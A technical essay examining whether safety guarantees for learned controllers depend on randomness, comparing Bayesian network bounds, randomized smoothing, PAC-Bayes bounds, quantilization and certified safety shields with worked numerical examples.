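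The guarantee holds only for the BNN that represents the system. The paper compared HMC with variational inference, which gave five to ten times less uncertainty about the system. For controllers trained for reward, the average bound was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with HMC, but success rates were similar (83 and 79 per cent). Overconfidence in the model can therefore produce a better certificate without a comparable gain in safety. For controllers that maximised the bound, the bounds were similar (0.76 and 0.79).

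The calculation also assumes new model weights at every step, although the real system follows the same physical laws throughout. Suppose an action is dangerous in 10 per cent of the models in the posterior, weighted by probability. If one dangerous step is enough for a crash, the chance of a crash in five steps is 10 per cent with fixed weights and 41 per cent with new ones. If a crash requires five dangerous steps in a row, the chance is still 10 per cent with fixed weights but only 0.001 per cent with new ones. The assumption can therefore make the bound too pessimistic or far too optimistic.

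### Verifying the warning

Defenders of random weights can reply that a threshold rule needs verification too. The proof has to cover the normal action, the braking action and the switch between them. If braking has already been certified to keep the system inside an invariant set, the verifier then has to search that set for a state in which the normal action leads outside but the spread stays below the threshold. If no such state exists, the system is safe for all time.

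With a fixed list of networks, this is a search over a deterministic function. Twenty networks of 65 weights each have 1,300 weights, far fewer than the 17,000 in the deterministic controllers verified in 2022. However, calculating the spread makes the function more complicated. The search is much harder to define for a camera-based controller, because nobody can describe in advance every image that an unfamiliar object might produce. Engineers then have to rely on simulated drives, which provide a statistical guarantee.

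The other objection is that software usually estimates the spread by drawing weights at random, which makes the controller random again. Suppose the car brakes when fewer than 60 per cent of the sampled networks come close to the chosen action. If the true share for some image is 50 per cent, the car should brake, but with 20 new draws it fails to do so 25 per cent of the time. With 200 draws, it fails about 0.3 per cent of the time. The bound that Michelmore and colleagues use requires 738 networks for each image to keep the error in the estimated share below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

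Sampling more networks helps a probabilistic guarantee but not a sure one. With a Gaussian posterior, there is always some chance that all the sampled networks agree, however unfamiliar the image. The controller therefore has some chance of driving on in every state, so a sure guarantee can't rely on the warning.

An engineer can avoid this by drawing the weights once, storing them and using the same list for every image, so that the same image always gives the same result. A list that misses a particular warning will miss it every time, but testing can reveal this before the car is on the road. HMC already produces a finite list of weight vectors, and the separately trained networks of Kahn and colleagues also form a fixed list once dropout is turned off.

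If only the output weights are random, as in the smaller certified controllers of Lechner and colleagues, the variance formula above gives the spread from the values of the hidden neurons, without sampling. With 16 hidden neurons that all output 1, plus a bias, and a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight, the spread is 0.1 × √17, or about 0.41. But if the weights are independent, the spread can't rise in a gap between two groups of data, which is where a warning may matter most. Allowing the 17 weights to be correlated removes that restriction, and the software can still compute the spread exactly from a 17-by-17 table of covariances.

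## Guarantees that depend on the controller being random

A warning system can stay deterministic by storing a fixed list of weights, but three other kinds of guarantee seem to need live random draws. If they do, premise 3 is false. All three proofs compare two probability distributions. The engineer knows the failure rate under the first, shows that no outcome is much more likely under the second, and can therefore bound the failure rate there. This comparison can fail for a deterministic controller because such a controller puts all its probability on a single action or a single set of weights.

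### Noise on the sensor readings

An attacker who slightly alters a camera image or a distance reading may completely change a neural network's action, and tests without an attacker don't reveal this weakness. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to each reading before the controller receives it. The network can be deterministic, but the noisy input makes its action random.

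At step t the controller receives o(t) + ε(t) + δ(t), where o(t) is the true reading, ε(t) is the attacker's change and δ(t) is the noise, with standard deviation σ in every component. The attacker has one budget B for the whole run:

√(‖ε(1)‖² + ‖ε(2)‖² + …) ≤ B

Success can be any yes-or-no property of a run, such as scoring above a threshold or staying in the lane. If a run without an attacker succeeds with probability at least p, then under attack

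P(success) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For p = 99 per cent, the bound is 97 per cent if B is half of σ, 91 per cent if B equals σ and 63 per cent if B is twice σ.

Because of the noise, the readings with and without the attack follow overlapping bell curves, so shifting a curve by B can't make any event much rarer if B is small compared with σ. An attacker can also adapt to earlier states, actions and noise, but Kumar and colleagues prove that in the worst case this does no more harm than using the whole budget on the first reading. They also construct a task in which the bound is exact. As σ shrinks to zero, B/σ grows without limit and the bound falls to zero.

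As in the snowball game, the guarantee depends on a secret, here the generator's seed. An attacker who has the seed knows δ(t) before choosing ε(t), and so in effect faces a deterministic controller.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two control problems and two video games, running each smoothed controller 10,000 times without an attacker to estimate its performance. In Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed controllers were guaranteed a higher average score under any attack within the budget than undefended controllers achieved under an actual attack. When the smoothed controllers were attacked, they also scored much higher than the guaranteed minimum, though the attack may just have been weak. In a full game of Pong, the guarantees did not scale with the length of the game.

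### What a known model would add

An engineer can compute the bound from test runs without using the equations of motion. The one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) shows what the engineer gives up by not using them. The system starts at 0, and states above 1 or below −1 are unsafe. The controller sets u(t) to −0.7 times the reading.

With smoothing noise of σ = 0.2, the chance of leaving the safe interval within 1,000 steps is below one in a million, so 10,000 test runs will almost certainly all succeed. If they do, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of success, p, is at least 0.9997. An engineer who knows the equations can instead switch off the noise and calculate that an attack with budget B moves the state by at most 0.81B.

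| Attack budget B | Smoothed controller, equations unknown | Noiseless controller, equations known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Fails in at most 0.8% of runs | Never fails |
| 0.5 | Fails in at most 18% of runs | Never fails |
| 1.0 | Fails in at most 94% of runs | Never fails |
| 1.3 | No useful bound | Some attacks succeed |

The noiseless controller has a guarantee that holds with certainty and for unlimited time against budgets for which the smoothing bound is almost useless. But the smoothing bound would hold for any controller and any system with the same test results, including a network too large to analyse.

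### Averaging the noise away

A controller can also average over the noise internally and then act deterministically. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this for controllers that estimate the future reward of each available action. It averages each estimate over Gaussian noise added to the reading and takes the action with the highest average. If the averages are exact, the same reading always produces the same action.

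This controller keeps a guarantee, but a different one. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible estimates. No change to the reading smaller than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

can alter the action. With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.03. The guarantee covers one action in one state, whereas the bound for the random controller covers the whole run.

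To bound the total reward over a whole run, Wu and colleagues work out which actions an attack of a given size could cause in each state, follow all of them, and record the lowest total reward. This is a lower bound on the reward under any attack of that size. However, the method requires a deterministic environment, and the number of action sequences to follow can grow very quickly. In the game Freeway, the lower bound matched the reward under real attacks over a wide range of attack sizes. In Pong, the method gave bounds above zero only for small attacks and little smoothing noise.

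The proof also requires the exact average, which software normally estimates from a finite number of noise samples. As with the warning rules, reusing a stored list of samples keeps the controller deterministic, but here the proof no longer applies. The exact average, taken over a bell curve, changes gradually with the reading, but an average over 100 stored samples can jump wherever the network's output jumps. An attacker who knows the list can look for a reading where many of these jumps coincide.

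The bound on the whole run doesn't automatically apply to a deterministic controller, though deterministic versions are possible in special cases. For the linear controller above, averaging over the noise gives back u = −0.7x. Kumar and colleagues also cite a deterministic smoothing method that two of them developed for static tasks. It handles attacks measured by the sum of the absolute changes.

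The guarantee from smoothing also weakens in longer runs. Wu and colleagues let the attacker change every reading by up to ε, for a total budget of ε√H over H steps. With ε = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and 100 steps, the random controller's median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of its reward without an attack. Over 10,000 steps, the budget is ten times σ and the bound guarantees almost nothing. A larger σ would strengthen the bound, but only helps if the controller still works with that much noise. Freeway controllers tolerated noise with σ up to 1, while in Pong a suitable σ was between 0.01 and 0.03.

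### A bound for environments the robot has never seen

A robot that avoids collisions in 1,000 training environments may still crash in a new one. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) bounds the average loss in new environments, where the loss of each run lies between 0 and 1. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees that hold up to a stated error with a stated confidence.

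Before seeing the training environments, the engineer chooses a prior distribution P₀ over controllers. After training, the engineer has a second distribution P, from which the robot draws its controller. P doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

average new cost ≤ average training cost + √[(D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

The divergence D(P‖P₀) is the average of ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) over controllers w drawn from P. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as P concentrates on controllers that were unlikely under the prior.

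For 1,000 environments, a divergence of 10 and 99 per cent confidence, the logarithm is ln(2√1000/0.01) = 8.75, and the added term is √(18.75/2000), or about 0.097. If controllers drawn from the distribution crash in 5 per cent of training runs, they are therefore guaranteed to crash in at most 14.7 per cent of new runs, on average.

Majumdar and colleagues simulated a ground robot among cylindrical obstacles and compared a slightly tighter form of the bound with the crash rate in 100,000 additional environments.

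| Training environments | Guaranteed crash rate, at most | Estimated true crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

They also tested the method on a small drone. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the drone had a guaranteed success rate of at least 88.6 per cent, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. That result is compatible with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it, because a drone with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed in at least 18 of 20 flights about 9 per cent of the time. The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones, though an extension of the method allows the two distributions to differ by a limited amount. With 5,000 training environments, the extension guaranteed the ground robot a success rate of at least 80.3 per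 cent among obstacles that tended to be larger than those in training. The robot's estimated true success rate among these larger obstacles was 91.8 per cent.

The bound applies to the crash rate averaged over both environments and controllers. A bound of 12 per cent can hold even if one controller in ten crashes every time, as long as the others crash in only about 2 per cent of runs.

### Why a single controller breaks the bound, and how to repair it

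Suppose a controller has ten weights, each with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1, and training narrows each weight's distribution without changing its mean. With the same 1,000 environments and 99 per cent confidence, the added term is 0.12 if each standard deviation shrinks to a tenth and 0.27 if it shrinks to a millionth. If it shrinks to zero, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, because a continuous prior gives any single controller probability zero.

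A small controller can be very nearly deterministic and keep a useful bound, but a large one can't. With 1,000 weights, shrinking each standard deviation to a tenth of its size already raises the added term to 0.95.

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic policies may be preferable in safety-critical settings and leave the conversion to future work, but in several cases it is simple. The drone chose among only 100 candidate controllers. For any one candidate, the chance that its true crash rate exceeds its training rate by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²), so the chance that this happens to any of the 100 is at most 100e^(−2Nt²). Setting this to 1 per cent gives t = 0.068 for N = 1,000. An engineer could pick the candidate with the lowest training crash rate and add 0.068 to get an upper bound on its true crash rate with 99 per cent confidence. The formula for distributions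 adds at least 0.066 even when the divergence is zero, so randomness improves the bound by almost nothing here.

If the engineer has environments that played no part in training, the number of weights doesn't affect the guarantee either. A test in 1,000 such environments bounds the average cost of one fixed controller to within 0.048 of its test result, with 99 per cent confidence. That margin is about half the 0.097 in the earlier example, but training and testing together use twice as many environments. Using 500 environments for training and 500 for testing would widen the margin to 0.068 and leave the controller fewer environments to learn from.

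Majumdar and colleagues trained a random controller to grasp objects with a robot arm. The training data guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6 per cent, and the controller succeeded on 82.0 per cent of 1,000 test objects. A deterministic network trained without the divergence term succeeded on about 78 per cent. If it was tested on the same 1,000 objects, that result guarantees a success rate of at least about 73 per cent, which is higher than the random controller's guarantee from training. The test also raises the random controller's guarantee, to about 77 per cent. Randomness and the divergence term may have improved learning, but the deterministic network doesn't need either for a guarantee.

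A third repair, known as a disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound, keeps the training data and draws one controller w from P for permanent use. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training environments and the draw together,

new cost of w ≤ training cost of w + √[(ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

The guarantee holds because controllers drawn from the prior P₀ rarely do much worse in new environments than in training, and drawing from P instead makes a controller w only P(w)/P₀(w) times as likely. If the logarithm of this ratio is 10, the added term is again 0.097, but it now applies to the controller the robot actually uses. An engineer who draws ten controllers and keeps the best has to account for the chance of error in each draw, which raises the term to 0.103.

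In this version, the random draw happens once, before deployment, and the controller is deterministic from then on. An engineer can therefore also verify it with any method for deterministic controllers.

### Drawing from the best tenth

The third guarantee concerns harm that the engineer can't describe. A delivery robot that maximises a score for speed may take a faster route across a playground if nobody thought to penalise this. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a safeguard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, describes a system that draws its action at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) calls this system a q-quantilizer, where q is the fraction it draws from.

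Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. Restricting the draw to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. For any kind of harm c that is never negative, it follows that

E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) · E[c under the trusted distribution]

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of a million recorded human manoeuvres, 100 of which were harmful, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.1, the robot draws at random from the 100,000 manoeuvres with the highest scores. Even if these include all 100 harmful ones, the chance of choosing one is at most 1 in 1,000. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring manoeuvre could choose a harmful one every time.

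The cap holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has listed. The quantilizer has the highest expected score of any strategy that satisfies the cap for every possible harm. A deterministic choice keeps some protection only if that choice is common in the trusted distribution. Always taking an action that people take in 10 per cent of similar situations multiplies expected harm by at most ten, the same limit as for q = 0.1. For an action they take once in a million situations, the limit is a million.

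The cap depends on two demanding assumptions. The trusted distribution has to be safe in the situation where the robot uses it, and an action has to be as harmful when the robot takes it as when a person does. In practice, the engineer would probably sample from a network trained to imitate people. If that network produces harmful manoeuvres three times as often as people do, the cap rises to 3 in 1,000. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment published by Forethought calls how to train such a system an open problem. A simple approximation is to sample ten actions and take the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so its probability rises at most tenfold and the same cap applies.

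### Repeated draws

Even when harm can only come from single decisions, not combinations of them, the risk adds up. Over 1,000 independent decisions, a robot whose chance of harm per decision is at the cap of 1 in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once, compared with 10 per cent for the trusted distribution. The expected number of harmful decisions is still at most ten times as high.

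The cap can fail completely when harm depends on a sequence of actions. Suppose people accelerate hard at one step in ten, independently each time, and the car crashes only after five hard accelerations in a row. People do this once in 100,000 five-step sequences. If hard acceleration scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at every step, so the car always crashes. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of an action by at most ten at each step, but over five steps it can multiply the probability of a sequence by 100,000. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

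The engineer can restore the cap by ranking complete five-step plans and drawing one from the best tenth. The crash probability is then at most 1 in 10,000. This lowers the robot's score, because it can no longer pick from the best tenth at every step. The engineer can also apply this method to whole controllers, by drawing one from the best tenth of a trusted distribution over deterministic controllers. The chosen controller is deterministic, and its expected harm is at most ten times the distribution's average. But all the risk then lies in that one draw, since a harmful controller may do harm on every trip.

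### Where the randomness has to stay

Premise 3 holds for guarantees that cover every run, because replacing a random choice with a fixed one from its support can't weaken them. The three guarantees in this section concern averages or probabilities, and none proves that every run is safe. How far they contradict the premise depends on when the random draw has to happen and whether another method could replace randomness.

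PAC-Bayes control is the weakest example of a guarantee that depends on randomness, because the controller can be fixed before deployment and a separate test set often provides the same kind of guarantee for a controller chosen in any way. Quantilization also allows a single random draw before deployment, but a test can replace that draw only if the engineer can recognise the harm. About 3,000 trials without harm show with 95 per cent confidence that a deterministic controller causes harm less than once in 1,000 trials. Such trials can't rule out harm that only becomes visible years later or that nobody thought to record, so in those cases random selection provides a guarantee that testing can't.

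Smoothing is the clearest exception to the premise, because it needs fresh noise while the controller is in use. With smoothing, tests run without an attacker can establish a bound on the effect of every attack within the budget. No number of these tests can provide the same guarantee for a deterministic network that the engineer can't analyse, because two networks may behave identically on every tested reading while one of them fails when a reading changes slightly.

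The noise doesn't have to come from the controller, though. If an attacker alters the road markings and the camera then adds Gaussian noise of known size, the same theorem applies to a deterministic controller. It doesn't apply if the attacker alters the signal after it leaves the camera. Real sensor noise is also rarely exactly Gaussian.

In the closed loop, smoothing with Gaussian noise on the readings removes the one-number system's sure guarantee even when nobody attacks, as Gaussian action noise does. Bounded noise can avoid this. If the noise on each reading is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the action noise is at most 0.35 and the system stays surely safe without an attacker. An attacker whose changes to the readings total A in absolute size can then raise the probability of failure by at most A, so a total change of 0.1 adds at most 10 percentage points.

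Unlike a reachability proof, none of the three methods needs an exact model. Suppose wear has increased the growth factor of the one-number system from 1.2 to 1.8. With u = −0.7x, deviations now grow by 10 per cent per step. The controller would still pass a reachability proof based on the old factor, but test runs on the real machine would soon end in failure, lowering the smoothing bound calculated from them. But test runs would expose the same fault in a deterministic controller, so this advantage comes from testing the real system, not from the random actions.

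## Random choice inside a certified set of safe actions

A controller can act at random and still keep a sure guarantee if an engineer certifies a set of safe actions for every state and confines the random choice to that set. By the support argument, a proof for the set covers every way of choosing from it. Redrawing extreme noise and restricting a Bayesian network's weights to a box each apply this idea to a particular controller. More general methods build the set from a model of the system, then accept proposed actions from any controller.

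### Allowed actions in a finite model

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) computes such sets for systems with finitely many states and actions. In one example, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor moves at random, and the probability of a collision must be at most λ = 0.1. The robot knows the probabilities of the janitor's moves, but it can learn how much fuel it uses on each surface only by driving.

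The software gives each action in each state a switch and gives each state s a number p(s). It looks for values that meet four conditions:

- Every state has at least one action switched on.
- p(s) is 1 in every bad state.
- For every action switched on in s, p(s) is at least the average of p over the states that the action can lead to.
- p is at most λ in the starting state.

In any solution, p(s) is an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state from s. The third condition holds for each allowed action separately, so it also holds for any random mixture of them. The robot can therefore explore at random among the allowed actions without a new proof.

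Allowing every action that some safe controller uses can permit unsafe combinations of actions. In an example with a limit of 0.3 on the failure probability, the robot chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another. Only the combination of a and c is unsafe, with a failure probability of 0.36. Each of the four actions belongs to some safe controller, so this rule would allow all four, and the robot could combine a with c.

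The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the software by Junges and colleagues finds one safe set at a time instead of describing every safe controller at once. The robot learns the lowest-cost behaviour within that set, then the software excludes that behaviour and looks for another set. In the janitor task, the first set already contained the best safe controller. In a task where an explorer has to stay in radio contact, the first set was safe but excluded much better behaviour. The best cost was 113.3 with the first set and 57.3 after the third, compared with an optimum of 54.5.

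The limit λ also applies to each run separately. A robot that learns over 1,000 runs with λ = 0.1 may have up to 100 collisions on average, so this kind of safe exploration suits a real machine only if λ is very small or a failure does little damage.

### A risk limit shared between branches

A shield is a program that checks each action while the system is running and replaces those it doesn't allow. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) extends shields to controllers that choose at random. When failure must be impossible, the shield allows an action only if the system can still avoid failure with certainty afterwards. If a random controller gives some probability to other actions, the shield deletes them and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The shield never interferes with a controller that is already safe.

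Heck and colleagues prove that when the permitted failure probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with safe controllers. Suppose a robot arrives at junction A or B with equal probability, each junction has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A controller that takes the fatal exit at only one junction is within the limit, but one that takes it at both always fails. When a controller proposes the fatal exit at A, the shield can't observe what that controller would have done at B. Blocking the exit may therefore interfere with a safe controller, while allowing it at both junctions may let an unsafe one through.

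The shield can instead divide the limit between the junctions in advance. It allows the fatal exit with probability up to q at A and up to 1 − q at B, so the total failure probability is at most 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5. With q = 0.5, the shield accepts a controller that tosses a fair coin at both junctions. To check these limits, the shield needs the controller's probabilities as well as the action drawn. If a faulty random number generator picks the fatal exit too often, the bound no longer holds. A shield that only allows or blocks actions, as the sets of Junges and colleagues do, keeps its bound even with a faulty generator.

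Heck and colleagues tested their shields on an agent trained only for reward and on one that chooses actions uniformly at random. The table gives the results for a shield built from recorded runs, with a permitted failure probability of 0.2.

| Task and agent | Failure probability without shield | With shield | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit, trained | 0.125 | 0.125 | 97% |
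| Corridor with a pit, random | 0.733 | 0.200 | 22% |
| Small drone delivery, trained | 0.240 | 0.200 | 66% |
| Small drone delivery, random | 0.962 | 0.000 | 72% |
| Large drone delivery, trained | 0.912 | 0.200 | 74% |
| Large drone delivery, random | about 1 | 0.074 | 77% |
| Power management, trained | 0.479 | 0.097 | 91% |
| Power management, random | 0.131 | 0.006 | 84% |

The shield kept both agents within the limit, even where the random one almost always failed without it. The results don't isolate the effect of noise, because the agents also differ in what they have learned. In the small drone task, the shield let the random agent take none of the permitted risk. This may be because the shield approves risky choices separately for each recorded history, and an agent that acts at random seldom repeats one. A version that ignores the history allowed 81 per cent of the random agent's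 choices and still kept the agent's failure probability at 0.027.

The experiments also show that a strict shield can be very conservative. In the corridor, a shield that permitted no risk allowed only 2 per cent of the trained agent's choices, even though the agent's failure probability of 0.125 was already below the 0.2 limit.

### The nearest safe action

A controller with continuous actions needs a different test, because nobody can switch infinitely many actions on or off one by one. Take the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) again, with every state beyond 1 or below −1 unsafe. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe interval and zero at its edges, for example h(x) = 1 − |x|. The filter requires

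h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x(t))

where γ is above 0 and at most 1. Each step may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance to the edge. At x = 0.8, γ = 1 allows every action from −1.96 to 0.04, which keeps the next state anywhere in the interval. With γ = 0.5, the next state must stay at least 0.1 from the edge, so the allowed actions run from −1.86 to −0.06.

If a proposed action fails the test, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that passes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) names barrier functions as one way to define the safe actions, though its experiments use other descriptions of the safe set. It assumes the safe actions form a convex set, so there is only one nearest action. This assumption may fail when a car is heading straight for an obstacle, because steering left and steering right can be equally close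 to the proposed angle.

### Clipping and redrawing

With a single action variable, moving to the nearest safe action is the same as clipping. The filter could instead discard an unsafe action and draw another. Both methods keep the system safe but produce different distributions over actions.

Suppose the state x is 0.8 and the controller is u = −0.7x + e, where e is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The next state is then 0.4 on average. The table compares the possible outcomes for γ = 1.

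| Next state | No filter | Clipping | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the safe interval | 11.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly on an edge | 0 | 11.8% | 0 |
| Between 0.9 and 1, including the edge | 4.4% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Clipping moves all the unsafe probability to the edges of the safe interval, almost all of it to the upper edge. Redrawing spreads it over the safe actions in proportion to their original probabilities. If the model is slightly wrong, clipping is riskier here, because about one step in nine ends exactly where the smallest unexpected push causes a failure. The engineer can reduce this risk by choosing a smaller γ or certifying a narrower interval.

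Redrawing works less well when the controller mostly proposes unsafe actions. If its average action would take the state to 3, four standard deviations beyond the edge, the computer needs about 32,000 draws on average to find a safe action, while clipping always needs one. The accepted actions still leave the state only about 0.11 from the edge on average.

### Noise inside the planner

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) describes a controller that makes the random choice inside a planning program. It uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The planner predicts what would happen under the most extreme disturbances it allows for and accepts a plan only if every predicted state meets the safety limits. In the paper's linear case, checking these extremes also covers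 all the disturbances in between.

Gros and Zanon compare three ways to make the controller's first action random:

1. Draw an action near the planned one and redraw until it is safe. Each check requires the computer to solve an optimisation problem.
2. Give each safe action a probability that falls as its planned cost rises. Sampling from this distribution generally requires solving many optimisation problems per action.
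3. Draw a random number d, add d · u to the planning cost, where u is the first action, and solve the changed problem once.

The controller picks the optimal plan from a certified set of safe plans. Noise in the objective changes which of these plans is optimal but not which plans are safe, so the probability of an unsafe action is zero.

If the planner minimizes ½(u − m)², where m is the preferred action, adding d · u moves the optimum to m − d. When m − d is unsafe, the planner returns the nearest safe action. This amounts to clipping, so probability again concentrates on the boundary, and the learner lacks the smooth probability density it needs to calculate its parameter updates.

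Gros and Zanon's solution is to add a penalty that grows without limit as the action approaches the boundary. In the one-variable example, the penalty is −τ · ln(y), where y is the distance from the upper edge. If the preferred action lies k beyond the edge, the planner chooses

y = (√(k² + 4τ) − k)/2

With τ = 0.01, the value used in their simulations, a preferred action exactly on the edge ends up 0.1 inside it. Preferred actions 0.5 and 1 beyond the edge end up about 0.02 and 0.01 inside, respectively. Different random draws now give different actions, so the density is smooth again, but most of the displaced probability is still close to the edge.

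### What the proof rests on

With allowed-action sets, nearest-action filters or the planner, the engineer doesn't have to analyse the network or its noise. Changing the network or the noise level requires no new proof as long as the certified set stays the same. The proof depends on the model of the system, the filter's software and a fallback action for cases where the filter can't find an answer in time. Marzari and colleagues say certificates of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

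The model is the weakest of these if the engineer has to learn it from data. Gros and Zanon require the planner's range of disturbances to cover every recorded transition, and they recheck this whenever learning changes the model. They acknowledge that with finite data, the probability of safety is still below 1. In their simulations, the learner improved performance without violating the safety limits, but its model didn't approach the real dynamics, because the learner adjusts the model for performance rather than accuracy.

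Newer shields have the same problem. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating its shield from new data. The learner has to explore actions both inside and outside the currently allowed set, which creates a trade-off between exploration and safety. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't need a model of the system, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and its theoretical results cover only deterministic environments.

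### When no safe action is left

A filter that looks only one step ahead can lead the system into a state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the motor in the one-variable example can't produce an action larger than 0.15 in either direction. At x = 0.9, full power takes the state to 0.93, which is still inside the interval. Two more steps at full power take it to 0.966 and then 1.009, so the system fails by the third step whatever the controller does.

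The filter therefore has to keep the system in a smaller, invariant set. At the edge of that set, the motor must at least cancel the 20 per cent growth. This gives 0.2|x| ≤ 0.15, so the filter must keep x between −0.75 and 0.75. If wind can add up to 0.1 per step, the motor has only 0.05 left to cancel the growth, and the range shrinks to −0.25 to 0.25.

Only the wind and the motor determine the range, so it shrinks just as much for a deterministic controller as for one that chooses at random among the allowed actions. At the very edge, full power in one direction is the only allowed action, so the controller cannot choose at random.

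If the wind exceeds 0.1, the state may leave the certified range, and the filter may then have no action that it can prove safe. In that case, the engineer can only specify a fallback, such as full power towards the centre, which may not bring the system back. Markgraf and colleagues define their filter only for states in which a safe action exists.

### What the filter hides from the learner

A filter can also slow learning. At x = 0.8 with γ = 1, the proposals 0.04, 0.5 and 2 all become the action 0.04 and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Small changes to a proposal of 0.5 don't change the reward, so a deterministic controller that proposes 0.5 can't learn from them that a lower action might be better. If it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, about 18 per cent of its proposals fall within the safe range, where the learner can compare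 them.

Whether the filter biases the learner's estimates depends on how they are calculated. Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate for a random controller remains unbiased if the learner uses the probability of the original proposal and the reward of the action carried out. With redrawing, the learner must also account for how its parameters affect the chance that a proposal is accepted. Gros and Zanon describe this effect as difficult to estimate when each safety check takes a lot of computation.

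### Random and deterministic controllers behind the same filter

Markgraf and colleagues trained a random controller with the A2C algorithm and a deterministic one with TD3, using the same filters for both. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They trained each version seven times and tested it with ten random seeds.

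The experiments compared two ways of attaching the filter. In the first, the learner treats the filter as part of the environment. In the second, the filter is part of the controller, and the learner calculates how changing the proposed action affects the filtered action. For A2C, the two methods are mathematically identical and gave the same results. For TD3, the first method was often better, and several training runs with the second failed to converge. This is because a proposed action can move further outside the safe set without changing the filtered action, so the calculated effect in that direction is zero.

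Penalising the distance between the proposal and the filtered action largely solved the problem. With such a penalty, the better of two improved versions of the second method always matched or beat the first for TD3. However, building the filter into the controller took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. For A2C, a penalty clearly helped with the pendulum and the quadrotor, helped slightly with energy management, and slightly worsened performance around obstacles, where the best route runs close to the unsafe area.

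In these experiments, the random controller was simpler to combine with a filter, but only during training. After training, the engineer can use the random controller's average action and keep the filter, which guarantees safety with or without the randomness. The study doesn't establish which controller performs better in operation, because A2C and TD3 differ in more than their use of noise.

### Whether a logged seed is enough

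An assessor may have several reasons to ask for a deterministic controller in an aircraft or car, and recording the random generator's seed addresses only some of them.

Investigators can replay an accident if the log contains the random seed, the sensor readings, the software version and the number of random draws so far. Clipping uses one draw per action, so the time step gives the number of draws. Redrawing uses a varying number, so the computer should record the count at every step.

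Logging the seed isn't enough to make the same situation produce the same action every time, because the action also depends on how many random numbers the controller has already drawn. The engineer could compute a new seed from each sensor reading, but the controller would then be deterministic, and two almost identical readings could produce completely different noise.

An assessor may also require the controller to choose every action by a deadline. In the example at x = 0.8, the first five draws are all unsafe about once in 44,000 decisions. At ten decisions a second, that would happen about every 74 minutes if the car were always in that state. A program that allows only five draws therefore needs a certified fallback action, whereas clipping avoids the problem.

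A random controller behind a certified filter meets the requirement that it never take an action outside stated limits, whatever its random seed. Without a filter, even a deterministic network may repeat the same dangerous action in every test and on every trip.
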